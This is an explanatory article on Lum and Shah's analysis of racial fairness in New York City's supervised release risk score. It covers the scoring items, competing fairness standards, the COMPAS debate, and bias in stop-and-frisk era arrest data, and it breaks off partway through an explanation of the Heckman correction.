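# Kristian Lum and Tarak Shah's fairness analysis of New York City's supervised release risk tool

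## The supervised release tool and the report on it

In *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, Lum and Shah (2019) tested the risk score that New York City used to decide which arrested people could enter supervised release. The programme lets people await trial at home, with check-ins and services, instead of facing bail or jail. Lum and Shah compared the score with competing definitions of racial fairness and found that it met only one of the common statistical standards for comparing racial groups. Among people who were not arrested for a felony while their cases were open, the score had put Black people in the "high" risk category about twice as often as White people.

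The city stopped using the score to decide eligibility around the end of 2019, when it opened the programme to anyone awaiting trial.

### From arrest to supervised release

After an arrest, New York police either let the person leave with a ticket to appear in court later or hold them for arraignment, the first hearing before a judge. By law, arraignment should happen within 24 hours. People given tickets mostly faced minor charges and very rarely entered supervised release, so the score mattered mainly for people held in custody.

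Nearly half of all cases ended at arraignment with a guilty plea or a dismissal, according to *New York City's Pretrial Supervised Release Program* (Redcross, Skemer and colleagues, 2017). In the rest, a judge before 2016 could release the defendant on recognizance (a promise to return to court), set bail, or order remand (jail without the option of bail). The split in 2015 was 70%, 29% and 1%, according to *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* (Skemer, Redcross and Bloom, 2020), an evaluation by the research organisation MDRC. Only 11% of the people with bail set could pay it at arraignment. More than 40% never could, and stayed in jail until their cases ended. The city designed supervised release for people who would otherwise have had bail set.

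New York City had tried supervised release on a small scale since 2009, when a pilot for people facing nonviolent felony charges began in Queens. Pilots in Manhattan and Brooklyn followed in 2013. A task force that the mayor convened in 2014 recommended expanding the programme to all five boroughs and using a validated risk tool to pick candidates. The citywide version opened in March 2016, run by three nonprofits. Participants met a social worker one to four times a month, took phone calls between meetings, got reminders of court dates and could accept referrals to services such as drug treatment and job programmes. If someone missed an appointment, the nonprofit had 48 hours to tell the court, and the judge could then end the person's supervised release.

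Until mid-2019, a person had to meet several conditions to enter supervised release. The charge had to be a misdemeanor or a nonviolent felony. *Expanding Supervised Release in New York City* (2022), a brief by the Center for Court Innovation, one of the three nonprofits, lists further exclusions for domestic violence, class A felonies (the most serious class), felony sex crimes and felony gun charges. From August 2016, a pending violent felony case also disqualified a person. Staff had to reach a relative, friend or other contact who could confirm the person's tie to the community. The person's risk score also had to be below "high".

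The nonprofits kept staff at every arraignment shift, but the staff normally calculated a score only when the defence lawyer asked for it or agreed to it. Lawyers seldom asked, because a judge who heard that supervision was available might impose it on a client who would otherwise have been released without conditions. Skemer and colleagues counted 287,297 arraignments of people in custody between May 2017 and January 2019. About 72% involved an eligible charge, and fewer than one in ten of those, 20,073 cases, were screened. Of the screened cases, 83% qualified on the score. The score therefore excluded roughly 3,450 cases in 21 months, which is a small share of the whole caseload but substantial compared with the 11,004 people who entered the programme in its first three years.

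Judges usually learned only whether a person was eligible, not the person's score. New York's bail law let them consider the risk that someone would fail to return to court, but not the risk of a new crime. They did see a separate score for court appearance. The supervised release tool thus screened people before the hearing. If a person scored "high", the judge did not have supervised release as an option, however suitable the case seemed.

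### Who built the tool and who examined it

The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice (MOCJ) commissioned the tool from the Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) in 2014. MOCJ funds programmes across the justice system and is, according to CJA's *Key Partners in the Release Assessment Update Process*, the mayor's chief adviser on public safety strategy. CJA is the city's main nonprofit pretrial services agency, and its staff interview more than 200,000 people a year before they see a judge. It also ran the Queens pilot and later became one of the three nonprofits that operated the citywide programme.

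MOCJ chose felony re-arrest as the outcome the tool should predict, meaning a new felony arrest between arraignment and the end of the case. CJA then joined its own interview records to state criminal history records and tried several statistical models, but it did not choose among them, and the final points were adjusted somewhat by hand. MOCJ also chose to have five risk categories. Ciccolini examined the tool a year before Lum and Shah did, in a Columbia University master's thesis, *Actuarial Injustice* (2018), and reports that policymakers wanted five because they thought five would be easy to interpret.

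In October 2015 Eoin Healy of CJA described the tool's performance in a report that CJA did not publish. It gave an AUC of about 0.67, which means that if you pick at random one person who had a felony re-arrest and one who did not, the person with the re-arrest will have the higher score about two times in three. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Lum and Shah rightly call the result on par with many other risk assessment tools, but by the rule of thumb that Ciccolini cites, anything between 0.6 and 0.7 is "poor but fair". Ciccolini's own test, on about a thousand clients of the Legal Aid Society, gave 0.71, though it used a two-year follow-up instead of the usual pretrial period.

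An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, and two tools with the same AUC can distribute their errors very differently across racial groups. Healy's report showed how many people of each race landed in each category, but it included no test of whether the predictions held equally well for each race.

Kristian Lum and Tarak Shah took up that question at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum was lead statistician and Shah was a data scientist. Truth commissions, international criminal tribunals and human rights organisations have used the group's work, according to HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*. The Open Society Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which funds AI research, paid for the study. CJA provided anonymised data, its computer code and Healy's report, but disclaimed responsibility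 for the study's design, methods and conclusions. With this access, Lum and Shah could rerun CJA's model. Their weights matched Healy's exactly, so their fairness tests apply to the tool itself rather than an approximation of it.

### How the score worked

The tool added up points for eight items. The table lists the final points, which Lum and Shah reproduce from CJA, and shows how they apply to two invented people. One is an 18-year-old with an earlier arrest, an open case, a recent warrant and a recent misdemeanor conviction, who neither works nor studies. The other is 35, has a job and has no criminal history.

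| Factor | Points | 18-year-old | 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 16–19: +6; 20–29: +1; 30–39: −3; 40 or over: −4 | +6 | −3 |
| First arrest | No: +3; yes: −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Open cases | Yes: +1; no: −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Warrant in the last 4 years | Yes: +1; no: −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction in the last year | Yes: +2; no: −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Felony conviction in the last 9 years | Yes: +1; no: −1 | −1 | −1 |
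| Drug conviction in the last 9 years | Yes: +2; no: −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Full-time work, school, training or caregiving | No: +2; yes: −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Total** | **−16 to +18** | **+12** | **−15** |

(For misdemeanors, Lum and Shah's written description of the model has a nine-year window. Their tables have one year, and so does the version that Skemer and colleagues print from MOCJ.)

Age carries the most weight, with a ten-point difference between a teenager and someone over 40. Any earlier arrest is worth six points. A felony conviction is worth only two, compared with four for being out of work and school. The totals fall into five categories. The re-arrest rates below are CJA's, as Ciccolini reproduces them, and cover people who were free while their cases were open.

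| Category | Points | Felony re-arrest before the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −16 to −10 | 3% |
| Medium-low | −9 to −5 | 6% |
| Medium | −4 to 0 | 9% |
| Medium-high | 1 to 4 | 13% |
| High | 5 to 18 | 17% |

A score of +12 puts the 18-year-old far into "high". Until mid-2019, a person of that age with that score was ineligible for the programme, except in a youth pilot that opened in Brooklyn in March 2018. A 35-year-old with the same record scores 3, which is medium-high and eligible. An 18-year-old with no convictions or warrants can also be rated "high", with a score of 6, if they have one earlier arrest, that case is still open, and they have no job or school place.

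The 35-year-old who scored −15 would have passed easily but probably wouldn't have needed supervised release, since a lawyer would expect release on recognizance and not mention the programme. Most people who entered the programme were in the middle risk categories, with Skemer and colleagues putting 42% in medium and 33% in medium-high. Their scores, together with the charge and any aggravating factors such as unstable housing, also determined how often they had to report.

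The rates climb steadily from category to category, so the tool did sort people by their chance of a felony re-arrest. About 17% of people in the "high" category were arrested for a felony before their cases ended, compared with 7% of everyone. "High" is therefore a fair label only in comparison with other defendants, since most people in the category had no such arrest. Ciccolini also doubts that anyone who hears "high-risk" will think of 17%. In June 2019 the city raised the category's minimum score from 5 points to 9, but Lum and Shah's results all concern the older cut-off.

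### The 2009 arrests behind the numbers

CJA built and checked the tool on arrests from 1 January to 30 June 2009, and Lum and Shah used the same records. The records include only each person's first arrest in that period that led to custody. CJA left out people who had received only tickets and cases that had neither finished nor produced a warrant by the end of June 2011. Lum and Shah compared three groups: Hispanic people of any race, non-Hispanic Black people and non-Hispanic White people. Other groups were too small to analyse.

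The full dataset covers 92,004 people, of whom 47,370 were free for some time before their cases ended. Most of the fairness measures can use only those 47,370 because they compare predictions with what happened afterwards. Calculating a false positive rate, for instance, requires knowing who had no felony re-arrest. People jailed throughout their cases had no opportunity for a new arrest outside, and many of the others left out probably had no pretrial period at all, because many cases end at arraignment. Lum and Shah used all 92,004 people for demographic parity, which needs no outcome data because it compares only how often each racial group is placed in each category.

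Lum and Shah acknowledge that the smaller group of 47,370 may be a skewed sample of the people whom the tool would later score. Judges' decisions and the ability to pay bail determined who was released in 2009, and the sample would be skewed if Black and White people with the same chance of re-arrest were released at different rates. The group also includes 5,198 people with violent felony charges, who would have been ineligible for the programme whatever their score. Lum and Shah repeated their analysis without such cases and found no substantial change.

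Almost no one in these records could have been on supervised release, which in 2009 was at most a new pilot in one borough. The 17% for the "high" category therefore describes people who were out on bail or on their own recognizance, with no social worker checking on them. The 2009 data cannot show how the same people would have done under supervision.

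## What each standard of fairness says about the tool

Lum and Shah took most of their fairness standards from the debate over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a different risk score that the company Northpointe sold to courts. Critics and defenders of COMPAS measured different things, and each side's measurements were largely correct.

### The dispute over COMPAS

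The argument began in 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. A companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters followed 7,214 people for two years and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of a new arrest. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had scored above "low". Among people with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had scored "low".

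Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair by two other standards, predictive parity and accuracy equity. ProPublica's own numbers mostly support that reply. Among people with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants had a new arrest, and on a measure much like the AUC, COMPAS ranked both groups about equally well (62.3% and 62.5%). *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US courts' website, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a data error, which inflated the two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

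Lum and Shah applied both sides' standards and several others to New York's tool. The table lists the results for which they give figures.

| Measure | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Rated "high", among people with no felony re-arrest | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| Rated "medium-high" or "high", among people with no felony re-arrest | 11% | 22% | 17% |
| Rated "high", among everyone | about 5% | 11% | about 1.5 times the White share |
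| Facing a violent felony charge | 7.3% | 12.7% | 10.6% |

### Predictive parity

A tool has predictive parity if people in the same risk category are re-arrested at the same rate whatever their race. Northpointe argued for this standard on the grounds that nobody can tell at the time of the decision who will be re-arrested, so a fair comparison should group people by their rating. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) add in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if "high" means one level of risk for White people and another for Black people, a judge has an incentive to treat two people with the same rating differently because of their race.

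To test this, Lum and Shah sorted the 47,370 released people by category and race and calculated the felony re-arrest rate for each combination. The tool failed the test because White defendants had a lower rate than Black and Hispanic defendants in every category except the lowest.

This looks like bias against White people, because among those the tool kept out of supervised release, White people were less likely than Black or Hispanic people to be re-arrested for a felony. Lum and Shah offer another reading. If police arrested Black and Hispanic people more readily for the same conduct, the tool's leniency towards them partly corrected for that.

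Some of the gap may also come from the width of the categories. The "high" category ran from 5 to 18 points. If Black defendants in that range tended to have more points than White defendants, their re-arrest rate would be higher even if Black and White defendants with the same score were re-arrested at the same rate. MDRC's *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2020) warns that this can happen whenever an agency groups scores into categories. Lum and Shah tested the categories, which determined eligibility, so their result doesn't show whether the individual scores had the same problem.

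### Accuracy equity

Accuracy equity, Northpointe's other standard, requires the same AUC in every racial group. It was the only common statistical standard that the tool met, at least roughly. The difference between the White and Black AUCs is small enough that it could be due to chance. The Hispanic AUC is somewhat higher, but Lum and Shah judged the three similar in practice. There is no agreed threshold for how close the AUCs must be to meet the standard.

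The standard is also easy to meet, because the AUC for Black defendants compares Black people who had a felony re-arrest only with Black people who did not. Suppose CJA had added five points to every Black defendant's score. The order of their scores would be the same, and so would their AUC, but many more of them would have landed in "high". MDRC makes the related point that a measure with no cut-off can hide unfairness that appears once a court uses one, and New York's tool had a cut-off.

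### Equal false positive rates

Under ProPublica's standard, people who are not re-arrested for a felony should have had the same chance of avoiding a "high" rating, whatever their race. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Lum co-wrote, describes this as the perspective of "innocent" defendants.

To calculate a false positive rate, Lum and Shah had to decide which ratings count as predicting a re-arrest, and they tried two definitions. The first counts only "high", because only that rating barred people from supervised release. Among people with no felony re-arrest, the tool would have barred about 70 of every 1,000 Black people, 50 of every 1,000 Hispanic people and 30 of every 1,000 White people. Because these figures come from rounded percentages, the Black rate could be anywhere from just under two to three times the White rate.

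The second version also counts "medium-high", because the label suggests high risk. The rates rise to 22% for Black defendants and 11% for White defendants, again a ratio of two. A "medium-high" rating had milder consequences, though, since people who received it could still enter the programme.

Other evidence from New York is mixed. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues (2019) built a tool purely for research and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in the city in 2015. It used nine items, including the type of charge and the person's gender, to predict any new arrest within two years. Its AUCs were similar for Black (0.72), Hispanic (0.74) and White (0.72) defendants, but its false positive rates were 23%, 17% and 10% respectively. The same pattern appeared with different items, a different outcome and arrests from six years later.

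Ciccolini tested the city's actual tool on Legal Aid clients and found the reverse. The false positive rate was about 5% for Black defendants and 7% for White defendants. Among people rated "high", 24% of Black people and 30% of White people had a felony re-arrest. Ciccolini counted Hispanic people as Black or White, while Lum and Shah put them in a separate group. Only 70 people in Ciccolini's sample were rated "high", and the racial difference in re-arrest among them could easily be due to chance, so Lum and Shah's larger study deserves much more weight.

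Critics mainly object to what a court would have to do to meet this standard. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows that the most effective rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different cut-off for each race. In New York that might have meant barring White people at 5 points and Black people at some higher number. Picard and colleagues found a racial gap in their own tool and still rejected this remedy. A court would have to define each defendant's race, and the rule would probably face a challenge under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. These are good reasons not to adjust scores by race, but the gap still affects the people who were wrongly rated "high".

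### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires only that the tool place the same share of each racial group in each category. Mitchell and colleagues give two main reasons for wanting this. First, some decisions, such as release from jail, are better for the person whatever they go on to do, so it makes sense to look at who gets them. Second, the outcome may be badly measured, and the error would affect any standard that relies on it. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, think demographic parity can lead to terrible decisions, such as locking up women who pose no danger so that men and women go free at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending and sets it aside.

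Berk and colleagues' example is less persuasive here, because the tool controlled entry to a programme and a city can equalise access by admitting more people. Lum and Shah treat demographic parity as a measure of disparate impact, meaning a rule's unequal effect on different groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

The tool clearly failed this test. If staff had scored all 92,004 people, it would have rated 11% of Black defendants and about 5% of White defendants "high", and about 22% of Black defendants and just over 40% of White defendants "low". Staff actually scored far fewer people, and the racial gap among them could have been larger or smaller.

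The charge rules created a further difference between racial groups before anyone calculated a score. A violent felony charge made a person ineligible, and 12.7% of Black defendants faced one, compared with 10.6% of Hispanic defendants and 7.3% of White defendants. People with such charges had a higher rate of felony re-arrest after release than everyone else (8.8% compared with 6.6%). MDRC suggests a stricter test for rules that override a score, which is whether the charge improves on predictions made from the score alone. Lum and Shah don't report that comparison. A city might also exclude violent charges for reasons unrelated to prediction.

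### Standards for how a tool is built

Some definitions of fairness concern the procedure for making a tool and say nothing about its results. Lum and Shah checked three.

The simplest standard is to leave race out, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". The tool met this standard, since none of its eight items is race. Lum and Shah say the current literature mostly treats the standard as a straw man. Other items can carry much of the same information as race, and in this tool a previous arrest alone changed the score by six points. Green (2020) argues more broadly in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that algorithms that count as "fair" can reinforce discrimination.

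Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend a second procedure, a single threshold for everyone. They imagine a policymaker who wants to prevent violent crime but also weighs the harm of jailing people. If the policymaker considers jailing one person as bad as 0.2 violent crimes, then jailing someone is worthwhile only if their chance of committing a violent crime is above 20%. This calculation doesn't involve race, so the best threshold is the same for everyone.

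New York's tool used the same cut-offs for all races. According to Healy's report, CJA picked the cut-offs that gave the best AUC, which are those that best preserve the ranking of defendants. It did so without assigning a value to preventing a crime or to keeping a person out of the programme. Lum and Shah conclude that the tool met the single-threshold standard in form only. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the argument for a single threshold assumes that scores are good estimates of each person's true risk. In New York, people of different races in the same risk category had different re-arrest rates, so the same cut-off in points may have meant different levels of risk for different races.

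The third procedure includes race when fitting the model, because otherwise items that correlate with race, such as previous arrests, can absorb some of its effect and end up with the wrong weights. To score a person, the statistician then averages the prediction over the racial make-up of the whole population, so the person's own race doesn't affect the score.

Lum and Shah refitted CJA's model this way. Race was a statistically significant predictor, but the new predictions were highly correlated with the old ones. When they rated the same share of people "high", the racial make-up of that group hardly changed. This suggests that most of the racial disparity came from the items themselves rather than from distorted weights, as Black defendants were more likely to have the histories that earned points.

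### Why the standards conflict

After the COMPAS dispute, several researchers proved that no tool could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova's version uses an equation that holds for any group of people and any cut-off:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- **FPR** is the false positive rate.
- **p** is the share of the group with a re-arrest, also called the base rate.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated "high" who have a re-arrest. Predictive parity for the "high" category means that this is equal across races.
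- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a re-arrest whom the tool had rated "high".

The equation comes from counting the people the tool rates "high." Of the people who are re-arrested, the tool correctly rates a fraction TPR "high." For each correct "high" rating, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. The false positive rate is the number of mistaken "high" ratings divided by the number of people who are not re-arrested.

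If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this with invented numbers for groups of 1,000 people. In each group, the tool flags 30% of the people who are re-arrested.

| | Group A | Group B, same PPV as A | Group B, in between | Group B, same FPR as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a re-arrest | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
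| Correctly rated "high" | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrongly rated "high" | 120 | 60 | 85 | 127 |
| PPV | 20% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 6% | 9% | 13% |

When the PPVs are equal, a "high" rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but Group A's false positive rate is about twice Group B's. Equalising the false positive rates means wrongly rating 67 more people in Group B "high", which makes the rating much less likely to be correct for that group.

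Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off, using three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated, so that among people with a score of 10%, one in ten is re-arrested in every group. The second is that people who are not re-arrested have the same average score, *x*, in every group. The third is that people who are re-arrested have the same average score, *y*, in every group. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

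Black and Hispanic defendants in New York were re-arrested for felonies more often than White defendants, and the tool's predictions were far from perfect, with an AUC of 0.67. It was therefore certain to fail at least one of these standards. But the theorems show only that a tool can't meet all of the standards together, and a tool can easily miss several.

In the "in between" column, Group B has both a lower PPV and a lower false positive rate than Group A, so neither predictive parity nor equality of false positive rates holds. White defendants in New York were in Group B's position. Northpointe could answer ProPublica by pointing to predictive parity, but nobody could defend New York's tool that way. With the base rates and true positive rates unchanged, making a "high" rating mean the same thing for every race would have widened the gap in false positive rates.

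Lum and Shah conclude that whether the tool is fair, and whom it treats unfairly, depends on the definition of fairness. They add that designers could produce results like these through a deliberate compromise, giving up some predictive parity to get closer to other goals. Healy's report doesn't mention such a compromise, so Lum and Shah could not tell whether anyone had intended one.

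## Whether the arrest data and the model can be trusted

Most of these tests compare the tool's ratings with felony re-arrests. The city treated re-arrest as a sign that someone had committed a serious crime while awaiting trial. If police were more likely to catch offenders of one race than another, tests based on re-arrest could make an unfair tool look fair, or the reverse.

### A perfect prediction of a biased outcome

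Lum and Shah use an imaginary city to explain the problem. Half of the Black defendants and half of the White defendants there commit a serious crime while their cases are open. Police arrest all of the Black offenders but only half of the White ones. A risk tool then predicts re-arrest without error. The table shows the result for 1,000 people of each race.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a serious crime | 500 | 500 |
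| Have a re-arrest | 500 | 250 |
| Rated "high" | 500 | 250 |
| Rated "high" but have no re-arrest | 0 | 0 |
| Commit a serious crime but are not rated "high" | 0 | 250 |

The tool has predictive parity, equal AUCs and equal false positive rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because the theorem makes an exception for perfect prediction. Yet the tool rates Black defendants "high" twice as often as White defendants, although both groups offend at the same rate. Of the standards that compare racial groups, only demographic parity would reveal the problem.

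The example is deliberately extreme. For New York, the important questions are how unequal the chances of arrest were in 2009 and which group had the lower chance.

### Arrests in the stop-and-frisk years

CJA's data come from the years when New York police relied heavily on stop-and-frisk, in which officers stop people on the street, question them and often pat them down for weapons. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) ruled that the city had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Of the people stopped, 52% were Black, 31% Hispanic and 10% White, in a city that was 23% Black, 29% Hispanic and 33% White.

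Population shares alone don't prove discrimination, since groups may differ in how often they commit crimes. The results of the stops are stronger evidence. Officers seized weapons in 1.0% of stops of Black people and 1.4% of stops of White people, and other contraband in 1.8% and 2.3%, respectively. If officers had applied the same standard of suspicion to everyone, one would not expect stops of Black people to turn up weapons or contraband less often. The court-appointed NYPD monitor (2017) later summarised the ruling as finding that police had targeted Black and Hispanic people on less suspicion than White people.

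The number of these stops that affected the tool is harder to determine. Police made 575,304 stops in 2009, and 6% led to an arrest, according to DNAinfo (2010). That is about 17,000 arrests in half a year, if stops were spread evenly. CJA's half-year of data covers 92,004 people, so recorded stops probably led to at most a fifth of their arrests.

CJA's records don't show which arrests began with a stop, so Lum and Shah compared the charges in the data with those the state attorney general had found to be common in stop-and-frisk arrests.

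| Most serious charge | Stop-and-frisk arrests | All arrests in CJA's data | Felony arrests in CJA's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana possession | 14.9% | 11% | 1% |
| Any drug crime, including marijuana | 23.7% | 29% | 30% |
| Weapons | 12.3% | 5% | 9% |
| Trespassing | 13.8% | 6% | 0% |

MOCJ's decision to predict only felonies removed nearly all the marijuana and trespassing cases, the two most common results of a stop. That weakens the link to stop-and-frisk. But drug and weapons charges still made up 39% of felony arrests, and police have a lot of discretion over drug arrests even when they don't stop people at random. The NYPD's statistical report for 2009, *Crime and Enforcement Activity in New York City*, classes drug offences as "proactive enforcement" with no specific victim. Who gets arrested for them therefore depends largely on where officers look. *Fairness Evaluation in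 Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites national evidence that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but less than half as likely to be arrested for it.

Lum and Shah also calculated felony drug arrest rates by race and ethnicity in each borough. In Manhattan, there were 0.29 arrests per 1,000 White residents, 2.26 per 1,000 Hispanic residents and 4.51 per 1,000 Black residents. The Black rate was almost 16 times the White rate. In the Bronx, the Black rate (2.67) was less than three times the White rate (0.98). For weapons possession in Manhattan, the rates were 0.09 for White, 0.64 for Hispanic and 1.43 for Black residents.

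These rates are rough because the data record where people were arrested, not where they live, so a Bronx resident arrested in Manhattan counts towards Manhattan's rate. Lum and Shah assume that most drug and weapons arrests happen close to home. They also had no details of the charges at re-arrest, so they had to assume that re-arrests resemble first arrests. They accept that real differences in drug activity or weapons carrying could explain some of the gap.

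A police spokesman defended the arrests in 2013, saying that stop-and-frisk arrests ended in conviction about as often as other arrests (51% and 52%) (UPI, 2013). That is some evidence that the arrests were no weaker than others, but it can't show whether White people carrying the same drugs passed the same officers without being stopped.

### Arrests for violent crime

Many criminologists put more trust in arrests for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) give the reasons for this view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. The racial make-up of offenders, as described by victims, roughly matches that of the people arrested. Several studies have found that police are less likely to arrest Black violent offenders than White ones. Officers also have less freedom to ignore a violent crime than a minor one.

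New York's figures for 2009 fit this view. The NYPD used victims' descriptions to tally the race of suspects who were still at large when officers recorded the crime, and compared them with people arrested. For robbery, 70.6% of the suspects at large and 61.7% of the people arrested were Black. For felony assault, the shares were 54.3% and 50.8%. If police had caught Black offenders more readily than others, Black people should have made up a larger share of those arrested than of those still at large. The comparison is imperfect because the race of about a third of assault suspects was unknown.

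Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues then tested the idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states, not including New York. Police made an arrest in 36% of robberies by White offenders and 19% of robberies by Black offenders. The rates were 62% and 44% for aggravated assault, and the gaps were small for murder and rape. Much of the difference came from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were Black and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

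Fogliato and colleagues conclude that arrest is an unreliable measure of violent offending too. But the bias they found in robbery and assault is in the opposite direction from the one Lum and Shah suspect in drug cases.

Felony re-arrest combines drug crimes, robbery, assault and other felonies. Drug arrests probably exaggerate how much more often Black people offend than White people, while robbery and assault arrests may understate it. CJA's data don't include the charges at re-arrest, so nobody can calculate the net effect from them. Lum and Shah think the data probably contain racial bias. That is well supported for drug felonies, but for felony re-arrest as a whole, even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

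### How biased arrests would change the results

The direction of any bias in arrests matters most for predictive parity, where White defendants' lower re-arrest rates made the tool look too harsh on them. A group's re-arrest rate is roughly its rate of offending multiplied by its chance of being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 17% of Black people and 12% of White people rated "high" are re-arrested. If police catch White offenders only 70% as often as Black offenders, the two groups offend at about the same rate, because 12 divided by 0.7 is about 17. If police catch White offenders less than 70% as often, the tool is too harsh on Black people. If White offenders are more likely to be caught than Black offenders, as in the robbery figures, the tool is even harsher on White people than it looks.

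The gap in false positive rates is harder to attribute to felonies that led to no arrest. The tool rated 3% of White people with no re-arrest "high". Suppose some of these White people with no re-arrest had in fact committed a felony. They would not belong in the false positive rate, which covers only people who did not commit one. A proof by Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova implies that removing them lowers the White rate if the tool rated more than 3% of them "high", as it should if it has any skill at identifying offenders. The true White rate would then be below 3%, and the gap with the Black rate of 7% would be wider.

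Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found much the same with COMPAS. When they assumed enough hidden reoffending among White defendants to make the two races' reoffending rates equal, the disparities grew in most of the scenarios they tried. They treated the figures for Black defendants as correct and assumed that police make no wrongful arrests.

Lum had already made the general argument with Eckhouse, Ciccolini and a fourth author in a journal article, *Layers of Bias* (2018). They divide the problems with risk tools into three layers: the statistical definitions of fairness at the top, bias in the data below them, and at the bottom the question of whether courts should judge individuals by the behaviour of groups. They argue that if the lower layers are unsound, fairness in the top one is "irrelevant".

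New York's tool fails demographic parity however biased the re-arrest data were, because that test doesn't use them. Biased policing is a bigger problem for the tests that do, since it can affect both the score and the re-arrest outcome it is compared with. An arrest after an unjustified stop adds points to a person's next score, and a second such arrest makes the high score look correct.

Lum and Shah suggest building tools on more recent data, or on types of arrest that leave police less discretion. Ciccolini doubts that any adjustment to police data would be enough. Ciccolini argues that missed court dates are a better outcome in this respect because courts record them for every defendant, although only people who have been released can miss one.

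### Ciccolini's test on Legal Aid clients

In a thesis, Ciccolini separately tested the same tool on newer arrests, starting with 5,823 people whom the Legal Aid Society, which provides public defenders, had represented at arraignment in the first half of December 2015. Supervised release was not yet available citywide, so Ciccolini used criminal records and CJA interview forms to calculate the score each person would have received.

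The AUC for felony re-arrest was 0.71 overall, 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.77 for White defendants. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but because the sample was so small, this is weak evidence that the tool worked equally well for both. In Lum and Shah's much larger dataset, the AUC was higher for Black defendants, by a smaller margin.

Black defendants also had higher scores on average, −4.9 compared with −5.8. This difference was statistically significant but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Ciccolini also analysed CJA's own figures for more than 80,000 people, in which the difference was larger.

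When Ciccolini refit the model, only one of the tool's eight items, whether the person had been arrested before, still significantly predicted a felony re-arrest. Ciccolini then built a model that used only the number of earlier arrests, and its AUC was 0.70, almost as good as the full tool's. Models based on earlier convictions did worse. Ciccolini concluded that the tool was predicting police activity, not crime.

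The data can't support such a firm conclusion. Full records were available for only 17% of the original group, or 1,012 people, and Ciccolini doesn't show that they were typical of the rest. About 8% of them, or around 80 people, had a felony re-arrest. With so few re-arrests, a useful item can easily fail to reach statistical significance. When Lum and Shah refitted the model to CJA's 47,370 released people, who had more than 3,000 felony re-arrests, all eight items were significant. Ciccolini also had too little data to test the simpler model properly on new cases, and acknowledges that a larger study should check the result.

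The follow-up continued after cases ended and was also shorter than the two years the thesis describes. Its re-arrest records stop on 15 January 2017, about 13 months after the arraignments. Even so, arrest history clearly accounted for much of the tool's predictive power. This could be because police kept returning to the same people, because people who had offended before were more likely to offend again, or both.

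### The people missing from the model

Even with perfect arrest data, CJA could fit the model only to people who had been released. Judges had presumably detained some people for reasons that the data don't record, such as a threat made to a witness. This can make the model's weights wrong.

CJA tried to adjust for this with the Heckman correction, a method from economics with two steps. The analyst first estimates how likely each person is to appear in the data, and uses that estimate to calculate a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio:

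λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here *z* is the person's score in the first model, φ is the height of the normal bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*, which is the estimated chance of appearing in the data. The ratio is large for people who were released despite a low estimated chance of release. They probably had something in their favour that the data don't show. In the second step, the analyst adds the ratio to the re-arrest model so that this hidden difference doesn't distort the other weights.

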